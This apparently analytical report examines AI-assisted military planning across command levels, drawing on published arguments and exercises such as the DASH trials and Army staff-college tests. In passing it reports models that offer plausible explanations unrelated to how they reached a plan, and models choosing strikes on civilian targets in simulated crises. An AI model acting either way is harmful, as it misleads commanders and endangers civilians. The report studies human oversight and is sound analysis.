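*Alien Oracles* (Hill and Blair, 2025) predicts that advanced AI will put commanders in the situation William Tecumseh Sherman faced in 1863. His superior, Ulysses S. Grant, proposed to march a Union army away from its supply depots, deep into Confederate territory, and attack Vicksburg from behind. Sherman expected disaster but did his part, and the city fell.

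Hill and Blair expect AI to find plans that people would miss, and argue that the more original a plan is, the harder it will be to explain. They cite a move by AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that experts first took for a mistake but that proved pivotal. Asking the software for its reasons may not help, because it can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached the plan. A commander who rejects every such plan may lose to an enemy who accepts them. Hill and Blair are writing about the operational and strategic levels, so at the river the problem would fall mainly to the corps commander and those above.

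They want a check rather than explanations, and they borrow it from artillery, where crews fire only when independently calculated firing data match. Several separately developed AIs would work on the same problem. A plan would go to the commander if the AIs agreed on it, and a person would step in if they disagreed.

This check would catch a mistake that only one program made, but programs trained on similar material may all make the same one. It could also filter out the plans that Hill and Blair want commanders to trust. If one AI proposes Grant's march and four propose a safer route, a person has to settle the disagreement, and by Hill and Blair's own argument that person cannot tell whether the march is brilliant or mad. That person would also lack Sherman's advantage of knowing Grant and being able to argue with him.

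Critics in Military Strategy Magazine question whether language models are suited to planning at these levels at all.

### Machines that direct people

Sparrow and Henschke (2023), in *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, expect much of land and naval warfare to automate from the top down, with software replacing officers before robots replace riflemen. Scharre had compared human-machine teams to centaurs, in which a human head directs a machine's body. Sparrow and Henschke expect more minotaurs, in which a machine directs human bodies.

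The main reason for this view is that software has improved at ranking targets and choosing routes more quickly than robots have improved at crossing mud, loading guns or clearing buildings. In Amazon's warehouses, software already decides where to store goods to save time and tells workers what to fetch, and the workers could not find anything without it. In a river crossing, a squad might wear headsets that show each soldier where to land and which window to watch.

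An army could end up with minotaurs without deciding to. If the headset combines the view from every drone and its advice is usually right, a soldier who ignores that advice puts the rest of the squad at risk. Automation bias also makes people reluctant to ignore it. Sparrow and Henschke think the advice will eventually have "the psychological, or even normative and institutional, force of orders". A sergeant would then no longer exercise most of the judgment that the rank now involves.

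The robot assault near Lyptsi is mixed evidence. Robots did physical work, such as laying mines, that Sparrow and Henschke expected to need soldiers, but humans still directed the robots.

It is unclear how far up the chain of command this could go. Sparrow and Henschke hope that human officers would command any AI squad leaders. They also imagine that, once simulations can accurately represent real weapons and terrain, an AI could serve as a general, with civilian leaders setting its war aims. An article in Small Wars Journal on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at almost any mental task, proposes reserving only the decision to start a war for humans. Once the enemy had attacked, machines could defend without waiting for a president.

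Sparrow and Henschke are uneasy about machines sending people to their deaths. They consider the objection that this treats soldiers as mere tools, but find it hard to state without also condemning human generals. They weigh their unease against fewer deaths from friendly fire and a better chance of winning. They expect the law to hold a human further up the chain of command responsible, and at the river that could again be the colonel.

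### How an automated planner works

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, describe a planner stage by stage. They work in South Korea, two of them for the defence ministry and its research agency. Their planner is a design that nobody has yet tested as a whole. Applied to the crossing, it would work like this:

1. Inputs. The planner takes in the division's written order, maps, weather data, drone video and radio reports. Different models process images, language and data that change over time, and the system merges the results.
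2. Mission analysis. A language model extracts the intent of the commanders one and two levels up, the tasks they state and the tasks they only imply. If the order says to seize the crossing site, the model should infer that the brigade must also secure the road to it.
3. Analysis of the ground and the enemy. Software maps heights, roads and obstacles. It then places enemy units where enemy doctrine suggests, such as artillery behind a ridge, and corrects the picture with actual sightings. Solid lines mark units that someone has seen, and dashed lines mark guesses. The software also ranks what the enemy might do.
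4. Generation of courses of action. The planner combines possible routes, enemy positions and the brigade's own units into many candidate plans.
5. Simulated comparison. A wargame plays each plan against the enemy's most likely one and estimates its chance of success, the expected damage and how reliable the plan is.
6. Selection. The planner recommends one plan and shows where its advantages and weaknesses arise. The commander decides.

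The design automates planning only up to the choice of a plan, so a person or another program would have to write the brigade's order. People take part mainly at the start, when the division's order conveys a general's intent, and at the end, when the colonel chooses a plan. Park and colleagues insist that human commanders keep final authority and be able to trace the reasons for a recommendation. But if software had also drafted the division's order, the brigade's planning software would be interpreting text written by another program.

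Mission analysis needs the most precision, in their view, because a mistake there is likely to spoil every plan that follows. The guesses about the enemy could do similar damage, since a plan might show an 80 percent chance of success that depends largely on them.

The simulation is less detailed at higher levels of command. It can represent individual soldiers and weapons for a company or battalion, while for a division or corps it represents companies and battalions. Above the corps, each unit is a symbol on a grid with a single number for its combat power. Higher commanders would therefore make choices using a coarser picture, as generals with paper maps always have.

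The hospital would appear in the planner's survey of the area, which includes civilian buildings. But the main criteria Park and colleagues list for comparing plans do not include harm to civilians. Unless the colonel or a programmer added that criterion, a fast route through the hospital district could rank first.

### What headquarters use in 2026

The software in use or on contract does parts of this work. Thunderforge is the closest to an automated planner. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon, chose a team of Scale AI, Microsoft and Anduril to build it. It is meant to draft plans and orders and wargame courses of action under human oversight, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025). Scale AI advertises a time saving in the title of *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*.

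The Pentagon announced a second project, Agent Network, on June 25, 2026, according to MeriTalk. The CDAO, which leads the project, says it covers work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Agent Network is supposed to give commanders targeting options within seconds. The Pentagon said in its announcement, quoted by Defense One (2026), that the project "does not autonomously select or strike targets".

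Palantir's Maven Smart System is further along. It merges data from many sensors, and it suggested hundreds of targets in the Iran war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*. Smaller efforts include a supply-planning tool that the Marines are testing (Hlad, 2026, *Can AI help the Marines simplify sustainment in the Pacific?*) and dozens of apps that technicians prototyped alongside Transportation Command's operators during the same war (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*). The U.S. Army's *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* describes trials in a division.

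| System | Level it serves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Theatre: Pacific and European Commands | Prototype on contract |
| Agent Network | Theatre: Pacific, Southern and European Commands | Launched June 2026 |
| Maven Smart System | Theatre commands, and at least one regiment | In use |
| Marine "logistics decision engine" | Theatre | In testing |
| Transportation Command's apps | A command that moves forces worldwide | Wartime prototypes |
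| Army command-and-control trials | Division | Experiments |

Most of these systems serve headquarters far above the colonel's, while autonomous formations are replacing soldiers at the lowest levels. Battalion and brigade staffs sit between the two. If this pattern lasts, the colonel could have a human staff that takes orders from software-assisted headquarters and passes them on to machines.

Everyday staff work has changed less than the announcements suggest. One official told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with a commercial chatbot at home would take four hours on government systems (*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The official could not build agents on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform.

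According to Drinkall, China has also made AI in military planning a national priority. However, the United States offers the most public evidence of what armed forces are buying. There is too little reliable detail on Chinese research into a "virtual commander" to show what such a program can do or which command level it would serve.

### A regiment's copy of its colonel

The US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment, a brigade-sized unit in Germany, has automated some of its commander's work. In February 2025 Major Mike Eads, its executive officer, began building a ChatGPT persona of Colonel Donald Neal. Neal's call sign was Dragoon 6, so Eads called the persona D6.1. In *My Commander Is Available 24/7*, Eads (2025) explains that the chatbot interviewed him about Neal for a total of about eight hours. He also gave it Neal's standards for staff work, Myers-Briggs personality type and written command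 philosophy.

In a headquarters exercise, D6.1 drafted a mission statement, planning guidance and the criteria for comparing courses of action. Drafting the criteria took less than 30 seconds. The staff worked directly in Maven instead of making slides, and Eads reports that planning took about half as long, which he attributes to sections working in parallel. He would rather give a commander a plan that is 70 percent right in three hours than a better one in six to twelve hours. He also suggests building personas of enemy commanders for wargames.

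Eads treats the drafts as a starting point and warns against relying on them without review. The drafts still cover the part of planning that belongs most clearly to the commander, which Slim never left to his staff. Neal's staff could begin from a prediction of what he would want. That prediction may be good for a routine defence, but at the river it could not include a phone call from the division an hour ago or the colonel's first reaction to the hospital. By the time the colonel corrected the guidance, the staff might have spent its three hours on plans he would have ruled out.

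### Who decides when software drafts the options?

All but the most distant of these proposals leave the choice of plan to a commander. The main objection is that drafting the options already settles much of the decision. Suppose the brigade's planning software evaluates forty crossings and shows the colonel three, all of which go through the hospital district because the road there is fastest. The colonel chooses freely among them but never learns that another plan went around the town.

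Jensen and Strohmeyer accept part of this, writing that maps, estimates and orders carry the biases of whoever produced them, and that an AI model's training could influence a staff's decisions as much as a well-made briefing slide. Drinkall's experiments suggest how much the choice of model can matter. In simulated crises, Meta's LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per run, and Google's Gemini 2.5 chose 0.90. Both models are now old, but a colonel would hardly know which of a newer model's tendencies had influenced the plan.

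Defenders can reply that human staffs have always narrowed their commanders' choices. A tired captain may have dropped the best plan without telling anyone. Software could keep all forty plans and let the commander sort them by risk to civilians. A Relational Staff could also have one cluster of agents look for flaws in another's plan. These methods might well give the commander a wider choice than an inexperienced battalion staff would.

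The reply is fairly convincing for a single headquarters, but less so when several levels use the same software. In a human chain of command, the division, brigade and battalion each plan separately, so a captain at the battalion may notice a hospital that the division missed. Three copies of one model could all miss it. Buying different models for different levels would help. The Pentagon now uses several companies' models, though mainly to avoid depending on one that might fall behind.

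Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that planning also teaches the people who do it. Officers who have argued over a crossing for two days know why the plan avoids the town and can change it sensibly when the first landing fails, whereas a colonel who has read three summaries in ten minutes may have to ask the software again.

How much the colonel decides depends partly on what the colonel does before seeing any plan. A colonel who has already written the intent, ruled out the hospital district and set the criteria has made some of the most important judgments. If software supplies the criteria as well as the plans, as D6.1 did, the colonel chooses from a list ranked by the software's estimate of what the colonel wants.

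## The view that higher headquarters need human judgment most

William Barry, Blair Wilcox and Chase Metcalf, who teach at the US Army War College, want people to lead at the strategic level, where governments and theatre commanders decide what a war is for. They also worry that overworked staffs at divisions and corps may start following software without anyone having ordered it. At lower levels, they would accept machines directing people if a commander deliberately chose this.

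### The neocentaur, level by level

*Neocentaur* (2025), an article by Barry and Wilcox for West Point's Modern War Institute, extends Scharre's centaur model, in which a person directs a machine, to planning and other mental work. Their model has a version for each level of war.

At the strategic level, leaders use AI for advice and make the decisions themselves. All three researchers gave their reasons in an earlier article, also for the Modern War Institute. Starting or ending a war raises moral and political questions that leaders cannot fully answer with data. Faster warfare may also tempt leaders to strike first, and the researchers think courage and temperament are a defence against that. Their historical example is the fall of France in 1940. The historian Marc Bloch, who served on a French army staff, blamed it on leaders with rigid minds and little imagination. His account shows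 how much bad thinking at the top can harm everyone below, but it does not clearly support human leadership, because the leaders he blamed were human.

Barry and Wilcox see the greatest risk at the operational level, where they place division and corps headquarters. Staffs there must support a fight close by while creating plans for what comes next. A division's operations officer told them that when people or experience are short, it is easier "to edit than create". A tired staff might take a plan from software, tidy it up and send it out. Barry and Wilcox use the term "minotaur drift" for people gradually handing authority to software they were supposed to oversee. They believe this happened with Lavender, an Israeli targeting program. They think the danger is greatest for a division in a crisis and for a corps in large-scale combat.

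A Microsoft-funded survey of 319 knowledge workers, cited for this view, found that generative AI shifted people's critical thinking from gathering information to verifying it, and from solving problems to fitting the software's answers into their work. The survey is reasonable evidence that the work changes, but weaker evidence that a corps staff would stop using judgment, since a staff with time to verify a plan would still need judgment to do so.

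Barry and Wilcox propose giving each part of a headquarters different tools. Generative AI, such as a chatbot, composes its answers from probabilities and may give different answers to the same question. They prefer deterministic software, which always gives the same answer to the same inputs, or a hybrid of the two. A talented planner needs several hours to work out how long a brigade will take to drive from an airport to its positions over difficult ground, and how much fuel and ammunition it will use. They expect a hybrid system to do this in seconds. They would let intelligence and artillery planners use such tools to analyse terrain and targets, but would keep purely generative planning tools away from the officers who devise new plans.

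Other work from the War College partly supports this preference. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, found that Scale AI's planning assistant, Donovan, could not properly calculate or reason about geography. But Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, sees no clear basis for calling a probabilistic answer inferior if the model and its data are good enough. Deterministic software can also be wrong in the same way every time, for example if someone entered the wrong weight limit for a bridge.

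At the tactical level, Barry and Wilcox expect ground robots to struggle for years with the movement and teamwork of an infantry squad. They think small units more urgently need AI to help them understand what is happening around them and share that information with the rest of the force. They also think sergeants and lieutenants are becoming strategic leaders, because small actions can have large political effects.

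The earlier article said that machine direction might be appropriate at the tactical and operational levels, where speed favours it. It noted that a human partner adds nothing to the computer's play in chess games with 30 to 60 seconds per move. *Neocentaur* is stricter and permits machine direction below the strategic level "only by deliberate fiat". At the river, the corps commander might order the gun crews to follow the air-defence software's directions from 04:00 to 06:00. Unlike a habit, such an order has an author and an end time. But Barry and Wilcox do not specify who may give it, so a colonel under pressure could sign one for the whole brigade every night.

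### The art of command and three kinds of inference

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) give the clearest reasoning for the model in *AI Command and Staff*. They start from Army doctrine, which separates the art of command from the science of control. The art is the skilled use of authority, drawing on experience, intuition and knowledge of the troops. The science covers the systems and procedures that support command, such as reports, networks and timetables. Wilcox and Metcalf think software can assist with control but cannot take over the art of command. For example, a program might calculate that two battalions can cross a river before dawn, but the colonel may know that one of them lost its commander yesterday and is in no state to go first.

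A program could take account of that too if somebody told it. Wilcox and Metcalf therefore also need an argument about what software can do with the facts it has, and they base it on the difference between three kinds of inference:

- Deduction applies a rule to a case. The bridge carries 40 tonnes and the tank weighs 60, so the tank cannot cross.
- Induction generalises from past cases. The enemy has shelled every earlier crossing within an hour, so it will probably shell this one.
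- Abduction proposes an explanation for something puzzling. The enemy's guns have been silent since midnight, so perhaps they are out of ammunition, or perhaps the gunners are waiting for the bridge to fill with vehicles.

In *We'll Never Have a Model of an AI Major-General*, Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue that war demands abduction, which machine learning cannot replace with induction, even with more data or computing power. Wilcox and Metcalf agree, and add that the historian Lawrence Freedman found no meaningful pattern in command decisions since the Korean War, which would leave pattern-matching software with little to learn from.

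This argument fits the neocentaur model less well than its supporters suggest, because Hunter and Bowen apply it to tactical as well as strategic command. If they are right, software is as unfit to lead a platoon as a corps, and an army would have no more reason to keep human judgment at the higher levels than at the lower ones.

### Proofs and campaign plans

Barry and Wilcox also claim that generative models rely on algorithms that "by design, will inhibit novel recommendations in unforeseen circumstances". Two mathematical results from 2026 contradict this as a general claim about novelty. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. On December 2 Anthropic published Claude's solution to the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians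 had asked for decades whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself, and Claude constructed one that does not. Neither answer was in Claude's training data.

Defenders of the War College view can answer that a computer can check a proof. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the formal version of Claude's solution passed three independent checking programs. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Alpöge's proof is more than 250,000 pages long but comes with millions of lines of code for a machine to verify. With a reliable checker, a model can try many bad ideas and keep the one that works.

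The corps commander has no such checker for a plan to cross the river, and even the result may not show whether the plan was good. Pfaff points out that a plan may fail despite being the best one available, or succeed despite resting on a false pattern. Pfaff thinks Grant's march on Vicksburg, which Hill and Blair use as an example, may have been a gamble made under political pressure.

Some evidence suggests that AI's success on checkable problems does not carry over to other work. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Planning a campaign is probably closer to that research than to proving a theorem, although nobody can verify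 a human general's plan in advance either. Kapoor and colleagues also expect AI to keep improving quickly and plan to repeat the test with newer models. Their result shows a weakness in the agents of 2026, not the permanent limit that Hunter and Bowen claim.

The dispute is also partly about what "abduction" means. Wilcox and Metcalf mean inference about problems that nobody has faced before. Pfaff means forming and refining plausible explanations under uncertainty, and he considers AI particularly valuable for that. In his example, software detects that enemy vehicles are too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint or a hidden asset, such as an air-defence unit, and the software searches radio signals and supply movements for evidence of either. People supply the explanations here, though Pfaff thinks software can generate them too. A current chatbot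 could easily list both explanations for the silent guns, but deciding which one to risk a battalion on is harder.

Wilcox and Metcalf's own evidence for the limit is thin, and they call it anecdotal. In one exercise, students planning a response to a Chinese cyberattack left out Taiwan, and Donovan did not bring it up. But Taiwan is hardly an unprecedented topic in writing about China, and the students had missed it too. Standard tests do not help much, because they largely do not measure abductive reasoning or metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, according to *Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026). A program would need metacognition to know when a situation had gone beyond its experience.

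A better reason to keep human judgment at the higher levels is that an army can test software for platoons much more thoroughly than software for corps. A platoon's choices play out within minutes, and an army could compare software's choices with the results of thousands of small engagements. A corps may force a crossing of a major river only once in a war, and its commander may wait weeks to learn whether the decision was wise.

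Even so, some of the hardest judgments arise at the lowest command levels. Pfaff uses the economists John Kay and Mervyn King's distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which involve things like intent and deception and may stay unclear however much data arrives. Identifying a vehicle on the far bank is a puzzle, but a lieutenant also has to judge within seconds whether its crew means to surrender, which is a mystery.

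### Cheaper prediction

Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay defend human judgment by separating it from prediction, without claiming that software cannot produce anything new. In Georgia Tech's summary of their account, a decision consists of data, a prediction, a judgment about the best action given one's goals and values, and the action itself. Their National Interest article, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, illustrates this with an umbrella. Software can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying one.

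Machine learning makes prediction easier, which makes the good data and clear judgment needed to use it more valuable. Both may be scarce in war, so Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, expect armies that rely on AI to face uncertainty, friction and controversy, and to depend on people more than before. Suppose software predicts that the southern crossing will probably succeed with 200 casualties, and that the northern one is less certain to succeed but would result in 80. A better model would improve those estimates, but the general would still have to judge how many casualties a day's head start is worth.

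The mathematical results of 2026 do not refute this argument, but software that predicts judgments poses some difficulty for it. Eads's chatbot drafted planning criteria by estimating what his colonel would want. If such estimates are right nineteen times out of twenty, a busy commander may stop checking them, which is the drift that Barry and Wilcox fear. The commander's values would then remain the standard without anyone consulting the commander.

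Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument also does not show which level of command needs human judgment. An army could conclude that it needs one excellent general and far fewer captains. James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, would disagree with that conclusion. In a summary of *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022) for CSIS, he writes that dependence on AI makes people more important across the whole chain of command.

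### What the War College view would change at the river

The table applies the neocentaur model to the crossing. Barry and Wilcox say little about brigades and battalions, so the row for those levels is partly a guess.

| Level | What software could do | What people would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Government and theatre command | Advise on risks and likely reactions | Whether to widen the war, and when to end it |
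| Corps and division | Calculate march times, fuel and bridging; analyse terrain and targets | Devising the plans, checking the target lists, deciding whether to hit the distant radars |
| Brigade and battalion | The same calculations; direct people if a commander has ordered it | Choosing the site and the hour, and deciding when to override the software |
| Company and below | Help soldiers understand the fight; direct them if a commander has ordered it | Leading soldiers on the ground |

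Corps and division planning cells would change the most. A Relational Staff, whose AI agents write whole plans, would be ruled out there. Wilcox and Metcalf want planners to think about a problem before giving it to the software. Whoever briefs the plan must be able to answer for it, and planners who no longer understand their plan should switch the software off until they do.

These habits would also help with a problem raised in Modern War Institute's *Tolstoy's Complaint*. If commanders at every level rely on AI, an army that believes in decentralised command may end up centralising it inside an imperfect model. A corps that had drawn up its own plan could at least compare it with the software's. But an enemy with an automated staff might do in a few hours what takes a human planning cell two days. Barry, Wilcox and Metcalf themselves warn that a side that falls behind in decision speed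 may never catch up, so they cannot treat that delay as minor.

The model offers much less protection on the street outside the hospital. Campaigners for meaningful human control want a person to decide on each strike there, and Petraeus and Flanagan would require human confirmation within 500 metres. Barry and Wilcox would let software direct the platoon if a commander had ordered it, with no extra condition for civilians nearby. That is hard to reconcile with their own belief that small-unit leaders now make strategic decisions. If a strike by one platoon can force a head of government to answer for a burning hospital, the reasons for keeping a person in charge at the top also apply to that strike. An army could close the gap by adopting a confirmation rule for the drones alongside the War College's rules for the corps staff, since the two are compatible.

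## How automated staffs have performed in exercises and wargames

The four views differ partly in values, but they also disagree about three factual questions: whether software does staff work well, whether a senior commander can still judge when software fills the levels below, and whether automating several levels at once makes a war escalate faster. The trials in this section concern staff work. Jensen and Strohmeyer's argument depends on software planning at least as well as the officers it would replace, while Barry and Wilcox expect it to calculate well and plan badly. The results matter least to campaigners for meaningful human control, who would want a person to decide on each attack even if software did the staff work perfectly.

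### Reading orders and writing them

*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes a trial at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, which trains mid-career officers, that compared a human staff with an automated one. Fourteen students did mission analysis, the second of the seven planning steps, in the usual way, while two others used AI agents that they built on Vantage, a Palantir data platform. One agent read the whole order and listed tasks, shortages and risks. Another analyzed the terrain and the enemy, a third combined the results into a mission statement and a timeline, and a fourth turned everything into a briefing. The agents ran on equivalents of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

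The 14 students took about five hours, or roughly 70 person-hours. The pair took two hours, including one to set up the agents, for a total of 4 person-hours. The pair's briefing scored 60 percent equivalence with the larger group's, or 90 percent without the slides that relied on graphics. The agents could describe a map overlay but not draw one, and their section on terrain and the enemy scored only 30 percent. The briefing also lacked risk assessments, which the article attributes to gaps in the agents' instructions.

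These percentages measure how closely the agents' work matched the students'. A score of 100 meant an exact match, so an improvement on the students' work would have lowered the score, just as a mistake would. The article describes the agents' mission statement as clearer than the students', but it does not say who scored the work or whether the scorers knew which team had written what. It covers only one run, and the two students may have been better at building agents than most staff officers.

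In April 2026, the 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used AI throughout its planning in the field at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Three captains on its staff described the results for the Modern War Institute. When the division's order arrived, software extracted the tasks and deadlines, and the brigade sent its battalions a warning order within an hour. Later, the lead planner talked through a defence at a map for twenty minutes while a program transcribed him. Thirty minutes after that, the staff had a draft of the whole brigade order in the correct format. The brigade produced three orders in about 23 hours each, which left its battalions two-thirds of the available time for their own planning.

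The drafts contained wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (lines on the map that coordinate movement) and control measures that did not exist in the original order. Some travel times were off by thirty to sixty minutes, enough that a battalion could reach the riverbank after its smoke screen had blown away. The captains report that the section chiefs caught these mistakes because they refused to trust anything they had not checked. But the captains could report only the mistakes that somebody noticed, and a smaller staff might lose some of its experienced section chiefs.

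The captains were also judging their own staff's work. They did not compare it with another brigade's, and they did not name the models. Their tools worked on an unclassified network that nobody was jamming. DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach, tested limits* (2026) reports a lesson from the exercise that applies to all such tools. The brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that soldiers "still have to be able to fight without it".

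### Devising the plan

Bell's staff kept AI out of one step, the development of courses of action. The planner, the commander and the operations officer worked out each plan by hand at the map. They then used software to question the result. The executive officer, for example, asked it for awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through half an hour early.

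The captains defend this limit on principle, because a commander's responsibility cannot pass to a machine. Bell gave a more practical reason in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026): "Large language models don't really understand three-dimensional space." If that is the reason, the limit should apply only until the models can handle three-dimensional space.

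A Chinese test suggests that language models may be much worse at assessing a battlefield situation as a whole than at working out where units are. In *WGSR-Bench*, Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 424 questions about situations from recorded wargames to language models and to people from military academies and gaming communities. The people averaged 79.9 points and the best model, Doubao, averaged 58.2. Doubao came fairly close on where units stood in relation to one another, scoring 71.3 against the people's 80.1. On assessing the situation as a whole, people scored 85.9, Doubao 29.2 and the best of the models 37.5. The models dated from mid-2025 or earlier, and they were answering multiple-choice questions about a game.

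The US Air Force has reported much better results. In 2025 it held three two-week trials in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software companies wrote tools for air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. Each trial covered one narrow part of the managers' job. After the April trial, the Air Force said that AI had made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made (Breaking Defense, 2025).

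In July, software and a human team each had to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human team took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's options would not have worked. Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor assigned to a target under cloud. A person would need to know the weapon well to notice that kind of mistake.

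The official figures for the July trial are hard to reconcile. By Claude's numbers, the software was 120 times faster, or 400 times faster per option, but Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, said it was sixteen times faster. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) credits the software with 30 times as many options, but ten options are only about three times as many as three. The officials may have been averaging over different tools or runs. The department also said that the software was about as accurate as people, and that fixing one algorithm would have raised one company's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90.

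Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or around 300 per problem. Nobody could read that many, so the software's ranking would largely determine what a commander saw. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025) describes developers sitting beside the operators during 45-minute practice runs and adjusting their software to the feedback. That is a sensible way to build a tool, but a new crew and an unfamiliar problem would have made the final comparison harder for the software. One sergeant said the exercise had made him consider space-based sensors he would not have thought of himself. He also said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, so he would also have had trouble checking a recommendation to use them.

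The September trial produced the figure that advocates quote most. The task was now to draft whole courses of action, such as a bomber's route together with its refuelling, jamming and reconnaissance support. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid", and that it needed less than a minute. People took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans met that standard.

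The gap is large, but several features of the trial widened it:

- Ohlund compared the best tool with typical human performance, not with the best crew.
- The company behind that tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written material into a form its software could use, as Ohlund told Breaking Defense (2026).
- The organisers added bad weather by hand, because their simulation could not fully include it.
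- They also deliberately put the human operators under stress. This seems fair, since a staff at war is under stress too.

The data preparation matters most. At the river, reports would arrive late, in different formats and sometimes wrong, and nobody would tidy them for the software. "Viable" also means only that a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the mix of forces (Richards and Arrington, *The Machine Staff*, 2026). A crossing that sent every vehicle through the hospital district could still be viable.

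Even so, the gap between 97 and 48 is too wide to dismiss. Software most likely gave the Air Force good plans, but not Bell's brigade, because the Air Force's problem was more orderly. Aircraft have known ranges, fuel loads and weapons, so a program can check much of a plan by calculation. A brigade's plan depends more on mud, tired battalions and what the enemy will do. This fits Barry and Wilcox's view that software should calculate while people devise plans, but it suggests that the division of work should depend more on the kind of problem than on the level of command.

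In May 2026 the Air Force linked three tools from different companies. One identified what was happening, another chose weapons and a third drafted courses of action. A captain said his team could now complete five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). But the team had also had a week to practise, and the article reports that the analysis was still under way. Each tool in a chain like this must be more accurate than a tool used alone to give equally reliable results. If each of three tools were right 90 percent of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right only 73 percent of the time unless someone caught a mistake along the way.

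The newest DASH trial, in July 2026, put a Space Force officer in charge of a mixed crew and changed the rules of engagement during the runs. The Air Force's account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration in latest DASH*, gives no performance figures. It quotes Ohlund's plan to move on to ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, which are closer to what a brigade faces.

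### Ground plans for a battalion

In 2024, the US government invited companies to propose ways of automating course of action development for battalions. Schroder, Raskin and colleagues (2025) tried to do this with Palantir's AIP platform in *Understanding LLM Limitations in Tactical Mission Planning*. They trained a model further on manuals and other military documents, then tested it on scenarios written by senior military professionals. The model drafted effective plans for some of them, but it also misinterpreted data, gave inconsistent answers and could not properly combine its plans with graphics. A battalion that asked the same question twice might get two different landing points, though two human staffs might also disagree.

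The Army's experimental COA-GPT is at an earlier stage. Its designers tested it in 2024 in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II and compared it with other game-playing software, not with a staff. The test could show that a language model turned a written mission into orders quickly, but not that the orders would work against a real enemy. Gallitelli uses the program as a case study and warns about overfitting, in which software learns its training examples so closely that it performs poorly on new ones.

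The staff college has also used language models for the next step, playing each plan through against the enemy. That trial was described in Small Wars Journal in February 2026. Its organisers found the models helpful, but only when people first built a framework for the analysis and then ran the wargame.

### "The machine said it was okay"

A flawed plan does more damage if the staff stops questioning it. On July 18, 2025, officers on a course at the US Army War College played a game about the Pacific theatre. One team had Scale AI's Donovan, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The organisers at first discouraged its use because of problems in earlier games. As soon as they allowed it, the team asked Donovan for a solution.

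Donovan's plan looked sound but ignored resource limits. The players noticed this thirty minutes into the game, and even then one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf, who report the episode, say the team nearly lost because of the delay. They call the effect anchoring, meaning the first proposal a group sees limits what it considers afterwards.

Groups also anchor on plans written by people. To show that software makes this worse, the organisers would have had to give another team the same flawed plan, attribute it to an officer, and compare how long each team took to reject it. One player's remark in one game cannot show that software worsens anchoring, but it does show that trained officers can keep defending a plan after its main fault has been found.

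The students did depart from the software's advice in the War College's other game that month, which Wilcox and Metcalf cite because Donovan's advice never mentioned Taiwan. They finished with a policy far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so the month's evidence on deference is mixed.

### A corps headquarters with one officer

In another staff college exercise, the corps headquarters consisted of one medical service officer, who had little experience of targeting, and an AI agent built on Vantage. Below them, 61 students spent two weeks acting as the staff of the 25th Infantry Division while it crossed a river. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) reports that the agent supplied daily updates on three divisions, intelligence reports and assessments of damage to the enemy. When the instructors made a neighbouring division fall 12 hours behind, the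 agent produced two new intelligence questions about a possible gap between the divisions. By the third day it was projecting the enemy's advance five days ahead.

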